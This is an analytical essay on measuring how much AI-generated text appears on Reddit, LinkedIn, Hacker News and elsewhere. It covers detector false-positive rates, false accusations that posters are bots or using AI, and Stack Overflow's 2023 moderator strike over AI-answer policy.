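A false positive rate measured on one group of writers can mislead when applied to another. Chambers and Kelley found flag rates of 1.9% on autism forums and 1.5% on general ones. A researcher who used the general rate as the false positive rate for the autism forums would conclude, at 80% sensitivity, that about 0.5% of the posts there were AI-generated, even if people had written all of them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* accounts for this by estimating separate false positive rates for each detector, language, text length, type of web address and level of prominence on the web. It estimates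 that about 24% of web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and 32.8% of pages only in English.

Pew, using the same archive and, in part, the same detector, found 10% for English pages a month earlier, compared with 32.8% in *The uneven rise*. Correcting for detector errors cannot plausibly explain the gap, because the detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI text. The two teams probably counted different things. *The uneven rise* left out pages with under 500 characters of text and included text that a model had only revised, which detectors often miss.

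If a count of AI-written posts includes a forum's old threads, it will show a lower share than a count of this month's posts. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release, compared with 10% of all pages.

### Long comments on Reddit, 2022–2024

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, made the most detailed count of AI text on Reddit. They picked 51 communities by hand from the 1,000 with the most subscribers and sorted them into five types. They collected everything posted there from January 2022 to December 2024, including 38 million comments.

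The study ran Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is, only on comments of at least 250 tokens, or very roughly 190 words. This left 9.0 million comments, about a quarter of the total. The study counted a comment as AI-generated only if the detector gave it a probability of at least 0.99.

La Cava and colleagues call the presence of AI text on Reddit marginal. They give no overall share, but their figures imply that their detector flagged at most just under 1% of the comments they analysed. In discussion communities, it flagged no more than 1.28% of any community's comments in any month, or at most about 18,600 of 1.45 million. Those made up 20.8% of all flagged comments, so the total was at most about 89,000.

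| Type of community | Share of comments analysed | Share of all flags | Highest share flagged in one community and month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 18% | 30% | 6.3%, r/askscience, July 2023 |
| Social support | 50% | 27% | 7.7%, r/malefashionadvice, July 2023 |
| Discussion | 16% | 21% | 1.3%, r/politics, September 2023 |
| Identity | 7% | 18% | 8.5%, r/teenagers, February 2023 |
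| Chit-chat | 9% | 5% | 3.1%, r/funny, May 2023 |

The researchers conclude that AI text was more common in communities for technical knowledge and social support. The table supports this for information-seeking communities, where the detector flagged comments at about 1.6 times the average rate, but not for social support communities, which had half of the comments and only 27% of the flags, about half the average rate. The researchers may have compared individual communities, some of which had months with high rates, without weighting them by number of comments. They found very little AI text in r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth.

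Some of the highest figures may be false positives. The detector flagged comments in r/teenagers before ChatGPT existed. The researchers checked these by hand and found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attribute to older text-generating programs. Teenagers repeatedly pasting the same joke would also produce repetitive text, which Fast-DetectGPT would score as predictable. Among posts that start a thread, the highest share was 7.5%, in r/socialism in the last quarter of 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, two-thirds of the way through that quarter. The researchers also link a general rise in November 2022 to ChatGPT, which was available for only one day of that month.

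The researchers could have used the eleven months of data from before ChatGPT to estimate and subtract each community's false positive rate, but instead relied on the 0.99 threshold to keep false positives low. They report that lowering it to 0.95 doubles the estimated prevalence, and suggest that the true figure is probably higher than theirs. But without a false positive rate for each threshold, nobody can tell how many of the extra flags are AI text.

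At the peak, about 2% of users had a flagged comment, and between 10% and 40% of those users' comments were flagged. The researchers infer that a small group relies on AI for much of what it writes. Scattered false flags could produce a similar pattern, since a person who writes five long comments and has one wrongly flagged also has a rate of 20%.

Voting did not hide the flagged comments. The researchers compared votes on flagged and other comments in 102 combinations of community and month. They found a consistent difference in 26, and the flagged comments scored higher in 25 of those.

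An earlier study led by Zhen Sun ran a trained classifier on 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and estimated that about 2.5% were AI-generated. It used a different kind of detector and a different sample, so its higher figure does not show that La Cava and colleagues missed AI text.

### A difference between communities

In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied whether people had stopped asking strangers for advice. The number of posts in advice communities such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport had not fallen after ChatGPT's release, but AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human ones. They therefore compared these communities with hobby communities such as r/knitting, where a chatbot is less of a substitute for other members.

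They sampled up to 100 posts and 100 comments per community per month from January 2021 to November 2022, and again from January 2024 to November 2025. They discarded texts under 200 characters. Instead of flagging individual texts, they took the average detector score of each community in each period and calculated

extra change = (advice after − advice before) − (hobby after − hobby before)

This removes the false positive problem if the detector's bias towards each group's writing stays the same over time. To convert scores into shares, the researchers had four language models write posts to match 300 real ones and measured how much higher the AI posts scored. If AI posts score S units above human posts on average, an extra rise of d units in the advice communities means that their AI share rose by d/S more.

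For posts, d was 0.053. GPT-4o's posts scored 2.48 units above human ones, which gives an extra rise of 2.1 percentage points. Posts by GLM-5.2, the hardest of the four models to detect, scored only 1.56 units higher than human ones, which gives 3.4 points. The uncertainty is large, with an interval of 0.3 to 6.5 points under the GLM-5.2 conversion.

Ibrahim and Zaki scored 223,775 comments from 149 communities of all kinds and found no extra rise in the advice communities. Fast-DetectGPT gave a relative fall of 5.7 points, but a second detector, Binoculars, did not confirm it. Binoculars put the difference at −0.5 or −0.8 points, depending on which model the researchers used for the conversion, with intervals that include zero.

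This result does not measure the total share of AI-generated comments. If that share had risen by ten points in both the advice and the hobby communities, the method would have given zero. Average post scores fell in every group between 2021–22 and 2024–25, by 0.102 units in advice communities and 0.155 in hobby ones. If these scores measured the total, Reddit would have had less AI text after ChatGPT than before it, which is hard to believe. Something else about the posts must have changed, and the comparison with hobby communities cancels it out only if it affected both groups equally. The researchers say they cannot give the total share.

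Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars would also have largely missed a rise in AI-written replies if people in advice communities had switched to DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2. Fast-DetectGPT could hardly tell replies by those two models or Claude Sonnet 4 from human ones, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. Binoculars did well on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 but not on DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2.

### What people scroll past in 2026

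Two companies that sell detectors have published newer figures from browser extensions that label posts as people scroll. These figures measure what the extensions' users see, whereas the Reddit studies sampled archives that include comments hardly anyone read.

Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, reports on 1,002,627 posts and comments longer than 50 words that users of Pangram's extension saw between late April and the end of June. Pangram counted each item once and classed 13.8% as AI-generated. The rate varied greatly by site and length, according to a chart in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop*. On LinkedIn, Pangram classed 30% of items of up to 250 words as fully AI-generated and 41% of longer ones. The figures were 3% and 13% on Reddit, and 9% and 29% on X.

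Replies on Reddit contained much less AI text than top-level posts. Pangram classed 98.1% of replies as human, while it flagged 11.6% of top-level posts as AI-generated. The combined figure for Reddit was only 4.4% because replies made up 72% of the items. Even among texts of similar length, a top-level post was 5.25 times as likely to be AI-generated as a reply. On LinkedIn, top-level posts were 1.35 times as likely as comments to be AI-generated, but comments were slightly more likely to be when Pangram compared texts of equal length.

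Spero thinks Reddit's limits on rapid posting remove automated replies but let AI-written top-level posts through because there are fewer of them. That may be part of the explanation, but people may also find it less worthwhile to open a chatbot for a reply than for a long post.

Applying the correction formula with Pangram's claimed false positive rate of 0.01% would leave all of these figures almost unchanged. At 0.8%, the highest rate that Jabarian and Imas found on human reviews of around 100 words, the share of AI text would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1% among Reddit replies and stay at 41% among long LinkedIn posts. The chart may leave out some LinkedIn items, such as comments. LinkedIn supplied about a third of all items and 62% of the flagged ones, which implies that Pangram flagged about 26% of LinkedIn items, a lower rate than for either post length.

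The newest figures come from GPTZero's *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026), published on 3 December, which covers 43 million posts that users of the company's extension scanned between February and October. From July to October, GPTZero's detector flagged 18% of posts on five sites as AI. The rate was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X, and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. The detector flagged long posts more often, including 38% of those with 1,000 to 2,000 characters.

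In *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, Hutchinson (2026) presents GPTZero's data as a rise from about 10% of all posts in February to just over 19% in October. However, the February figure covers LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the October figure also covers Facebook and YouTube. Adding Facebook, where the share is 25%, would raise the average even if nobody changed how they wrote. The trend on a single site is better evidence of growth. According to Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026), the share on LinkedIn rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July. Even that rise could partly reflect new people installing the extension.

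### Who installs the extension, and who sells it

People who install an AI detector may see less AI text than typical readers. Spero told 404 Media that the Pangram data are probably a "lower bound", because users who care about AI text are more likely to block or mute the accounts that post it. James Noll, a software engineer who uses GPTZero's extension, told Bloomberg that he doesn't open the posts it flags. If a site's feed adapts to what people open, it will gradually show users like him fewer of those posts.

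The opposite bias is also possible, because someone whose feed is full of AI text has more reason to install a detector than someone who rarely sees any. Sharp (2026), a web developer who tried Pangram's extension, got the impression that its users pay for it, which would narrow the sample further. Pangram's data also come only from users who agreed to share their results. Nobody has compared these users' feeds with other people's, so it is unclear which bias is larger.

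Both companies gain customers if people believe that the internet is full of AI text, which is a reason to check their figures. 404 Media disclosed in its report that Pangram had formerly advertised on the site. Independent tests found that Pangram and GPTZero rarely flag long human texts as AI-written, so for LinkedIn the larger worry is how a company chooses which posts to count and which numbers to put in the headline.

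Figures from a third company show how much these choices can matter. AdNews' *More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (2026) reports that Originality.ai classified 81.2% of 5,000 public LinkedIn posts from July as likely AI, about double the share that GPTZero found. The posts covered nine topics, and each had at least 100 words. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* gives the company's January figure as 53.7%, from 3,368 posts by 99 influential people. The two samples differ so much that these figures are weak evidence of a trend.

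False positives are unlikely to explain the 81.2%. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 3.8% of human passages in Epoch AI's test, and correcting for that rate would hardly change the result. The gap more likely comes from which posts the company picked, and perhaps from how it treats text that a person wrote and a model polished.

Measurements by researchers without a commercial interest would help. Rutgers University's *Social AI Feed Detector*, for example, is a browser extension for a study of how much AI-generated content appears in people's X and LinkedIn feeds. It runs only for participants who have consented, so the study may still attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

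### Em dashes on Hacker News

Another kind of count uses no detector. Marginalia's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (2026), prompted by a feeling that bots had overrun Hacker News, compared about 700 recent comments from the whole site with about 700 from newly registered accounts. Em dashes, arrows and similar symbols appeared in 17.47% of the new accounts' comments and 1.83% of those in the site-wide sample. The new accounts also mentioned AI more often, in 18.67% of comments compared with 11.8%.

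A difference in symbols that large is very unlikely to be chance, but it does not show what share of comments are AI-generated. The correction formula shows why, if we treat the symbols as the detector. Suppose people with new accounts use these symbols as rarely as everyone else, so that f is 1.83%. Then 16% of the new accounts' comments would be AI-generated if every AI-generated comment contained one of the symbols, and 32% would be if only half did. Nobody knows the actual share of AI-generated comments that contain one, because it depends on the model and its instructions.

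The assumption about f is doubtful as well. New users may be younger, may write on phones that insert em dashes automatically, may have started using them after reading AI text, or may have had a model correct their English. Bestvater and colleagues also found em dashes about twice as often on web pages in 2026 as in 2023. The count is a good reason to look more closely at new accounts, but it is poor evidence against any particular one.

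Another count from the same month covers articles submitted to Hacker News rather than comments. For *How much of HN is AI?*, the blogger lcamtuf ran popular stories through Pangram, read the flagged ones, and judged that the flags made sense. This check is weaker than it sounds, because a reader who knows that a detector has flagged a text is primed to find signs of AI.

### Why the figures differ

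| Source | Place | Date | Unit and length | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Cava and colleagues | 51 Reddit communities | 2022–2024 | Comments, 250 tokens or more | Fast-DetectGPT, threshold 0.99, uncorrected | Under 1% overall, 8.5% at the peak |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | 149 Reddit communities | 2021–22 and 2024–25 | Comments, 200 characters or more | Change in average detector scores | No extra rise in advice communities; no total |
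| Spero | Reddit | April–June 2026 | Replies, over 50 words | Pangram, extension users | 1.9% |
| Spero | Reddit | April–June 2026 | Top-level posts, over 50 words | Pangram, extension users | 11.6% |
| Cui | Reddit | July–October 2026 | Posts | GPTZero, extension users | About 5% |
| The Decoder | LinkedIn | April–June 2026 | Over 250 words | Pangram, extension users | 41% |
| Cui | LinkedIn | July–October 2026 | Posts | GPTZero, extension users | 42% |
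| AdNews | LinkedIn | July 2026 | Posts, 100 words or more | Originality.ai, nine topics | 81.2% |
| Marginalia | Hacker News, new accounts | February 2026 | Comments | Em dashes and similar symbols | 17.47%, against 1.83% site-wide; not a prevalence |

The largest gap in the table is between sites. LinkedIn's figures are many times Reddit's, though both come from the same detector and extension over the same months. Spero notes that people seem more willing to let AI write for them on a professional site under their real names than on an anonymous forum. LinkedIn had also built an AI writing tool into its posting box.

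On Reddit, the measured rate of AI text depends most on whether the text is a post or a reply. Pangram's rate for top-level posts is about six times its rate for replies, so a single figure for Reddit mostly reflects the share of replies in the sample. La Cava and colleagues studied only long comments, where AI text is probably more common, but found a lower rate than Pangram did in 2026. Their data end in 2024 and their threshold was very strict, and either could explain the difference.

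Moderators may give much higher estimates than any of the Reddit figures here and still be right, because they see posts before anyone removes them, whereas Ibrahim and Zaki dropped removed and deleted items from their sample. Suppose that 30 of a forum's 100 new posts are AI-generated and moderators delete 25 of those. A moderator who says 30% is right about the posts that came in, but only 5 of the 75 that remain, or about 7%, are AI-generated.

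Moderators can also overestimate how much is AI-written. Users have reported much of what they read, so they see suspicious posts far more often than a random reader would. Their estimates also depend on how well they recognise AI text. In tests by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, inexperienced judges mistook about half of the human-written articles for AI.

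## Accusations of being a bot on Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News

Some readers who suspect a bot wrote a comment say so in a reply, and researchers can count those replies. Twitter users were calling each other bots in the site's early years, long before ChatGPT.

### "You're a bot" on Twitter, 2007–2022

Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected 22.3 million English-language replies that contained the word "bot", posted between April 2007 and December 2022. Many of these did not accuse anyone of being a bot. Two annotators labelled 2,000 of the replies by hand, and the researchers used the labels to train a language model to identify accusations. The model had a precision of 94% and a sensitivity of 92% on replies held back for testing. It identified just over nine million accusations in total. Accusations made up an average of 17.4% of the replies containing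 "bot" until 2016, and 46.3% from 2017.

To find out what people meant by "bot", the researchers trained a program that places words close together if people use them in similar contexts. In replies from 2007 to 2016, the closest words to "bot" included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron". An automatic toxicity rating also found that the accusations became much more hostile between 2015 and 2017, while the rating for ordinary replies hardly changed.

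The targets of these accusations also changed. In the early years, people accused accounts that behaved like software, such as company accounts that answered every complaint with the same request for a private message. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of accused tweets were about political subjects such as vaccines or the contest between Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Most of the other seven came from quarrels in which two users called each other bots.

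The researchers estimated the politics of 2,670 pairs of American users from the accounts each person followed. Most accusers leaned left and most of the people they accused leaned right, although left-leaning users also accused one another fairly often. Assenmacher and colleagues conclude that "bot" had become a way to dehumanise opponents by denying that they are people with opinions. They cite a smaller study by Halperin of 525 comments on Israeli politicians' Facebook pages in 2019, which found that partisans used the word to belittle human right-wingers.

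They also compared the accusations with scores from Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University that rates Twitter accounts from 0 (human-like) to 1 (bot-like) using features such as posting times, content and connections. They scored 13,638 accounts that at least two people had accused directly. Accounts accused before 2017 had much higher scores than those accused later. The correlation between the number of accusers and the score was weak before 2017 (0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and close to zero afterwards (0.08).

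The drop in scores is less certain evidence than the change in vocabulary. In about a third of cases, the accused tweet or account no longer existed, and the missing accounts would include any bots that Twitter had suspended. If Twitter became quicker to suspend bots after 2016, the remaining accounts would look more human even if accusers were as accurate as before. Botometer also makes mistakes.

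### Private checks with Botometer

A reader can also check a suspicious account privately. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, studied Botometer's server logs from September 2020 to June 2023. Most of the 251 million queries came from programs checking long lists of accounts. Elmas removed users who had ever made more than 500 queries in a day, and those who checked accounts faster than a person could read the results. That left 1,182,588 checks of 834,749 accounts, 85.3% of which had been checked only once.

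The checked accounts were older and had more followers than a sample of accounts that tweeted in the same period. Their median age was 1,418 days, compared with 728 for the sample, and their median number of followers was 591, compared with 154. Usernames ending in a long string of digits, which many people regard as the mark of a bot, were only slightly more common among checked accounts (9.6%) than in general (8.8%). The subjects of the tweets made a bigger difference. People checked accounts that posted about politics, cryptocurrency or products, and seldom checked fans of Korean pop music, who post often and repetitively. Elmas notes that English-speaking users of Botometer may not come across those fans.

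Most of the checked accounts did not look automated. The median score was 0.35, and only 16.5% of accounts scored 0.8 or more. Among the 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, the median was 0.63, and 28.3% scored 0.8 or more. By August 2026 the platform had suspended 22.3% of these accounts, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts.

Crowds may be better than individuals at recognising bots, but a high score could also attract a crowd. If one user posts a screenshot of an account's score, others may then check the account too. The suspensions are better evidence because they don't depend on Botometer, although platforms also suspend accounts for reasons unrelated to automation. Some crowds were merely curious. The largest, 217 people in one day, checked Elon Musk's account in the week that his legal claims about Twitter's bots were in the news.

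Private checks may also correspond more closely to actual automation than public accusations do. An accusation takes no effort and has an audience, so it is useful in an argument whether or not it is true. Checking an account requires visiting another website, and nobody else sees the result, so people have little reason to do it unless they want to know whether the account is a bot.

Botometer also let users label an account as human, bot or "cyborg" (partly automated) and explain why. Elmas found that users chose "human" in 3,528 of the 5,710 responses, and that 87.8% of the explanations for that label were claims about identity, for example that the account was the user's own or belonged to someone they knew. People who chose "bot" or "cyborg" more often cited evidence, such as how often the account posted or whether it coordinated with others. An account's owner is usually best placed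 to know that it is human, but often can't prove it to a stranger.

### "AI slop" on Reddit and Hacker News

Calling someone a bot on Twitter was a claim about the account, but since ChatGPT's release, accusers have often objected to the writing instead. In *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, Miklian and Katsos (2026) studied these newer accusations in 25 million comments posted on Hacker News and Reddit between 2023 and 2026.

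Researchers took a sample of 7,500 accusations of AI use and had a language model judge them. They then classified 300 confirmed accusations by what the accuser was doing, such as mocking the writer or protesting about AI in general. A language model can process far more comments than a person can, but it may miss indirect accusations. People associate the phrase "You're absolutely right!" with chatbots, so someone who replies with it may be accusing the other person of using one. If the model recognises "AI slop" more reliably than hints like this, the results will overstate the share of accusations that are openly insulting.

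The share of accusations with an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites, from a starting share that must have been below 10%. The researchers also tracked two older words, "shill" (someone secretly paid to promote something) and "astroturf" (used for campaigns made to look spontaneous). Use of those words did not rise similarly, which suggests that people had not simply become more suspicious of every kind of fake participant.

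Nearly all of the rise comes from the word "slop", which now accounts for 94% of insulting mentions. If the share of insulting accusations rose exactly tenfold and "slop" was rare at first, the combined share of all other insults fell to about 60% of its original level. That share would have held steady only if the overall rise was about 17-fold.

The rise may therefore partly reflect a new word replacing more neutral ones. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand AI slop, describes the term as fashionable in the media. Someone who would have written "ChatGPT wrote this" in 2023 may now write "AI slop" without being any angrier. The comparison with "shill" cannot rule this out, because "shill" is a different accusation. Still, "slop" expresses contempt, and the person accused may feel insulted whatever the accuser intended.

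Miklian and Katsos also report that the dominant tone shifted from mockery towards "gatekeeping" (deciding who or what belongs on the site) and protest about AI's wider effects. If this finding rests on the 300 classified accusations, it is tentative, because they average fewer than 40 per site per year over two sites and four years.

### Do accused comments look like AI writing?

The researchers then compared accused comments with matched comments that nobody had accused. The prose traits that statistically distinguish AI from human text did not help predict which comments drew an accusation. Miklian and Katsos conclude that accusations police who seems authentic but do not screen for AI.

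The result is evidence against the idea that accusers are usually right. But although the researchers describe the accused comments as human text, nobody knows which of them were AI-generated. A test of this kind can fail to detect the skill of even fairly good accusers if most of the comments they accuse are human.

Suppose that AI comments differ from human ones on some trait by half a standard deviation, a moderate gap. Suppose also that 2% of ordinary comments are AI-generated, close to the rate Pangram found among Reddit replies, and that 12% of accused comments are. Accusers would then pick out AI comments at six times the background rate but still be wrong 88% of the time. Because most accused comments would be human, they would differ from the others on this trait by only 0.05 standard deviations. A test with, say, 400 accused comments and 2,000 others would reliably detect gaps of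 about 0.15, so it would usually miss this one. If half of the accused comments were AI-generated, the gap would be 0.24 and the test would almost certainly find it. Combining several traits would make the test more sensitive. Even so, finding no difference in a sample of that size would suggest that most accusations are false or that the traits are poor guides to these comments, but would not show that accusers do no better than chance.

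Readers may also use cues that the researchers did not measure. Participants in the Collective Turing Test told Bouleimen and colleagues that some AI replies did not suit the context, or lacked swearing and other emotional language. A reader might also look at the account instead of the comment. In *Have you been falsely accused of AI-generated content?*, a discussion on Hacker News, one user complained that a quick look at their posting history would have disproved the accusations against them on Reddit. An accuser who checks the history could be right for reasons that analysing a single comment would not reveal.

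There is other evidence that accusers are often wrong. In blind tests, people who rarely use chatbots for writing mistook about half of human-written articles for AI. But the pattern that Miklian and Katsos found could come from people who sincerely mistake a careful comment for a chatbot's, or from people who say "AI" to silence an opponent without caring whether it is true.

The Twitter study has better evidence about motive because it found that accusers and accused tended to be on opposite political sides and that the accusations were hostile. Researchers could similarly test whether Reddit users accuse people they disagree with more often than people they agree with, and whether accusers back down when a writer shows an earlier draft.

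The right remedy depends on the accuser's motive. Miklian and Katsos argue that detection technology cannot resolve the problem because accusations increasingly serve a social purpose. That is probably true of people who use the accusation as an insult. A reliable detector might change the minds of sincere accusers, but detectors perform worst on short comments. In either case, moderators should not treat an accusation as evidence that a comment is AI-generated. Assenmacher and colleagues likewise warn researchers against using bot accusations to train or test bot detectors.

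### Reviews of books that are older than ChatGPT

Accusations in comment threads can rarely be proved false, but a book's publication date can sometimes disprove the claim that AI wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, by Victor Dibia, examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, collected in early 2026. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. It flagged 38 reviews, two of which did not mention AI.

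Two of the remaining 36 reviews were about books from 2018 and 2019, before any chatbot could have written them. In 2024, a reviewer claimed that most of the 2018 book was AI-generated, and in 2025 another wrote that the 2019 book "read like copied from ChatGPT". The publication dates show that these two accusations were false, but most of the books in the sample came out in 2023 or later, when a false accusation is much harder to identify.

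Seven of the 36 reviews gave no evidence, eight pointed to the style and seven to shallow content. Dibia suggests that "AI-generated" is becoming shorthand for formulaic writing. All six flagged reviews of computer security books covered certification exam guides, which are formulaic because they follow the published exam objectives.

Some reviewers of gardening books had better evidence. They complained about an author who did not seem to exist, photos of the wrong plants, and a colouring-book figure with leaves growing out of its head. Anyone can check claims like these without judging the prose, but forum comments seldom contain similar evidence.

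### What accused people report

Olivia Dreizen Howell, who co-founded an online divorce support network, posted on Instagram the day after Christmas about why people feel low after the holiday. A follower commented that the post was obviously AI-generated and off-putting. Howell had written it without AI and said so publicly and in private messages. She felt attacked and talked about the comment for weeks.

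People kept accusing Jenny Campbell, the deaf Reddit user who had tried to help a stranger, of being a bot. The accusations sometimes turned into harassment, according to WHYY, and the accusers seldom explained themselves. Campbell struggled to communicate as a child and came to rely on writing, and she suspects that people accuse her because she writes well. She was hurt that the first accuser, as she saw it, had not bothered to read what she wrote.

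Intelligencer's *The People Getting Falsely Accused of Using AI to Write* describes Jared Hewitt, who has a stutter and finds it easier to express himself by typing. He writes long, researched Reddit posts with paragraph breaks, even on mundane subjects, and a co-worker publicly criticised him for using AI. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, Olang attributes the resemblance to a Kenyan education that taught millions to write structured, balanced sentences with clear transitions, and argues that "ChatGPT, in its strange, disembodied, globally-sourced way, writes like me". Chambers and Kelley recount the case of an autistic professor who said that such accusations are common among autistic people.

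All of these people write carefully, and readers took that care as a sign of machine writing. Rough writing can draw the same accusation. In the Hacker News discussion, one person described publishing a transcript of a conversation with a non-native English speaker, and a Reddit user was convinced that the broken syntax proved it was AI-generated.

Most of the consequences that people described in the same discussion were small, unlike those in the more dramatic stories. The person who started the discussion had been accused over an answer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and said that deleting the answer would not have mattered. A software engineer accused by a colleague during a code review objected, and after talking it over, the two agreed on clearer expectations about disclosing AI use.

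The largest reported loss comes from publishing. Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers. Now human writers are on trial* reports that a novel by an author named Falade received an offer of more than $2 million in an auction with 14 bidders. Falade's agents then withdrew the manuscript, saying they could no longer authenticate how it had developed. Falade denies using AI and says racial bias shaped the response. The dispute is unresolved, so the accusation may or may not be false.

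These accounts show what kinds of harm can occur, but not how often, because journalists look for striking cases and the person who started the Hacker News discussion asked specifically for accounts of false accusations. In most of these cases, the only evidence that the writer did not use AI is the writer's own statement. Campbell's statement is probably true, given how much she has to lose by continuing to answer her accusers, but a person who had pasted in a chatbot's reply could say the same thing.

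Some writers respond by making their prose worse. Campbell calls putting mistakes into her comments "painful". *Does a typo prove you're human?* (Hindi, 2026) describes earlier research by Nicole Ellison of the University of Michigan, which found that people saw typos in dating profiles as a bad sign. Ellison now thinks a typo may suggest that the writer cared enough to write the text themselves, but it is a weak signal because anyone can tell a chatbot to make mistakes. As more people add errors on purpose, readers will also have less reason to treat polished writing as suspicious or clumsy writing as human.

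### Whether accused people post less

Researchers have measured much less harm than people have reported. Dibia's *Is This Book AI-Generated?* found no commercial penalty for books that reviewers suspected of being AI-generated. Their median bestseller rank was 5.5 in their categories, slightly better than the 7.0 of other books. However, the sample includes only books that were on a bestseller list at the time, so it would exclude any book whose sales had been ruined by suspicion.

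People accused of being bots on forums may stop posting. The closest evidence comes from the Botometer logs. Elmas took 367,244 accounts that had been active in the 90 days before someone first checked them, and looked for them in a 1% sample of all tweets from two weeks to about three and a half months after the check. Of these accounts, 17.1% did not appear in the sample, compared with 14.3% of accounts that nobody had checked yet but that someone would check at least 120 days later.

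The owners did not know about the checks, so the checks cannot have driven anyone away. Suspicious readers may also have accused some of these accounts in public, but the logs do not record that. Suspensions do not explain the gap, because as of August 2026 the platform had suspended 11.0% of a sample of the accounts that disappeared and 13.3% of a sample of those that did not.

The gap may come from the choice of comparison group. Elmas found that people mostly check active accounts, so an account first checked 120 days later has probably kept tweeting until then. Accounts that went quiet for good would rarely enter the comparison group, so it would show fewer disappearances even if suspicion had no effect. This would also explain why the gap widens with time. Checked accounts were slightly less likely than the comparison group to have disappeared after 30 days, 5% more likely after 60 days,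 and 29% more likely after 120. Elmas suggests that slow enforcement by the platform may explain the widening, and says the figures do not establish that suspicion causes people to leave.

The individual stories also leave it unclear whether accusations make people stop commenting. Campbell kept posting but changed how she writes, and Howell says she would ignore a similar comment in future. People who stopped commenting after an accusation may be less likely to appear in news reports or Hacker News discussions about it. Assenmacher and colleagues called for research on how bot accusations affect the people accused.

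Most of the data for such a study of Reddit and Hacker News already exist. Researchers could match accused comments with comments that drew no accusation, as Miklian and Katsos did, and then follow the people who wrote them. They could compare how often each person posted and how long their comments were in the months before and after that comment, and check whether they stopped using em dashes. Including only people who had a long posting history before ChatGPT would make it more likely that the accusations were false.

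## Removing suspected AI text on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

A comment accusing someone of posting AI text has no official force, but a moderator who agrees can delete the text and suspend its author. In 2023, the volunteer moderators of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fought with the company that owns the site over how much evidence a moderator needs before doing so.

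Stack Overflow is the largest of the 173 sites in the Stack Exchange network. Users earn reputation points for useful questions and answers, and people with enough points can edit, close or delete posts. Each site also elects a few unpaid moderators, who can suspend users.

### The ban, the private instruction and the strike

Stack Overflow's moderators banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022, days after the chatbot's release. *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow* (2022) reports that people had been flooding the site with such answers, many of them wrong. The moderators called the ban temporary and promised a final ruling after consulting the site's users.

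On 29 May 2023, the company that runs Stack Overflow privately told moderators to stop most action against posts they suspected of being AI-generated. The next day, according to *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), the company published a policy that conflicted with the private one. Under the private rules, moderators could still act if a user freely admitted using GPT for that post, but admitting to using it in general might not be enough.

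The moderators used a private chat server to organise a strike, which they announced on 5 June. Four days later their open letter had well over 1,100 signatures, including those of more than 100 of the network's 538 elected moderators, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). One striker told IT Brew that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more. A volunteer-run spam-detection program was offline during the strike.

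The strike had causes besides AI. Wu and colleagues read 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and staff. Many connected the strike with older grievances, above all the company's removal of a well-known moderator without warning in 2019. One former moderator thought the same dispute over AI would not have caused a strike in 2015. The interviews took place more than a year after the strike, so hindsight may have influenced them, but people also mentioned the 2019 incident in forum discussions at the time. During the strike, the company also stopped publishing its regular archive of the sites' content, which angered contributors who saw that content as free knowledge. The number of strikers therefore reflects distrust of the company as well as support for removing AI answers. *Reshaping platform governmentality* (Renard, Laaksonen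 and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the strike as a contest over power, in which moderators negotiated for greater autonomy.

### What each side could show

The company later made its private instruction public. Stack Exchange (2023) acknowledged that the differences between the two versions had caused confusion. According to the instruction, as reproduced by starball (2023) in *(Historical) Policy on the use of GPT Generators*, no GPT detector worked as advertised on the network's posts, and the detectors were creating "an alarming native language bias in suspensions".

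The finding about detectors is credible and fits what Weixin Liang and colleagues found that year with essays by non-native speakers. A commenter in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023) pointed out that the company's study used only 500 posts. That is too few to confirm an error rate of 1 in 1,000 but enough to show that a detector is bad. If a detector wrongly flagged 100 of 500 human posts, its true false positive rate would almost certainly be between 16% and 24%.

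The claim of bias in suspensions is harder to assess, because moderators would suspend more people from some countries if more people there posted AI answers. Critics of the policy pointed to a survey in which 82% of respondents from Brazil viewed AI tools favourably, the highest share of any country. If moderators in every case caught half of the users who post AI answers and wrongly suspended 1 in 1,000 of the others, they would suspend 2.1% of users in a country where 4% post AI answers and 0.6% in a country where 1% do. The first rate is more than three times the second, although an honest user has the same chance of being suspended in both countries. The company's concern could still be right, but showing this requires evidence that the suspended users had written their own answers.

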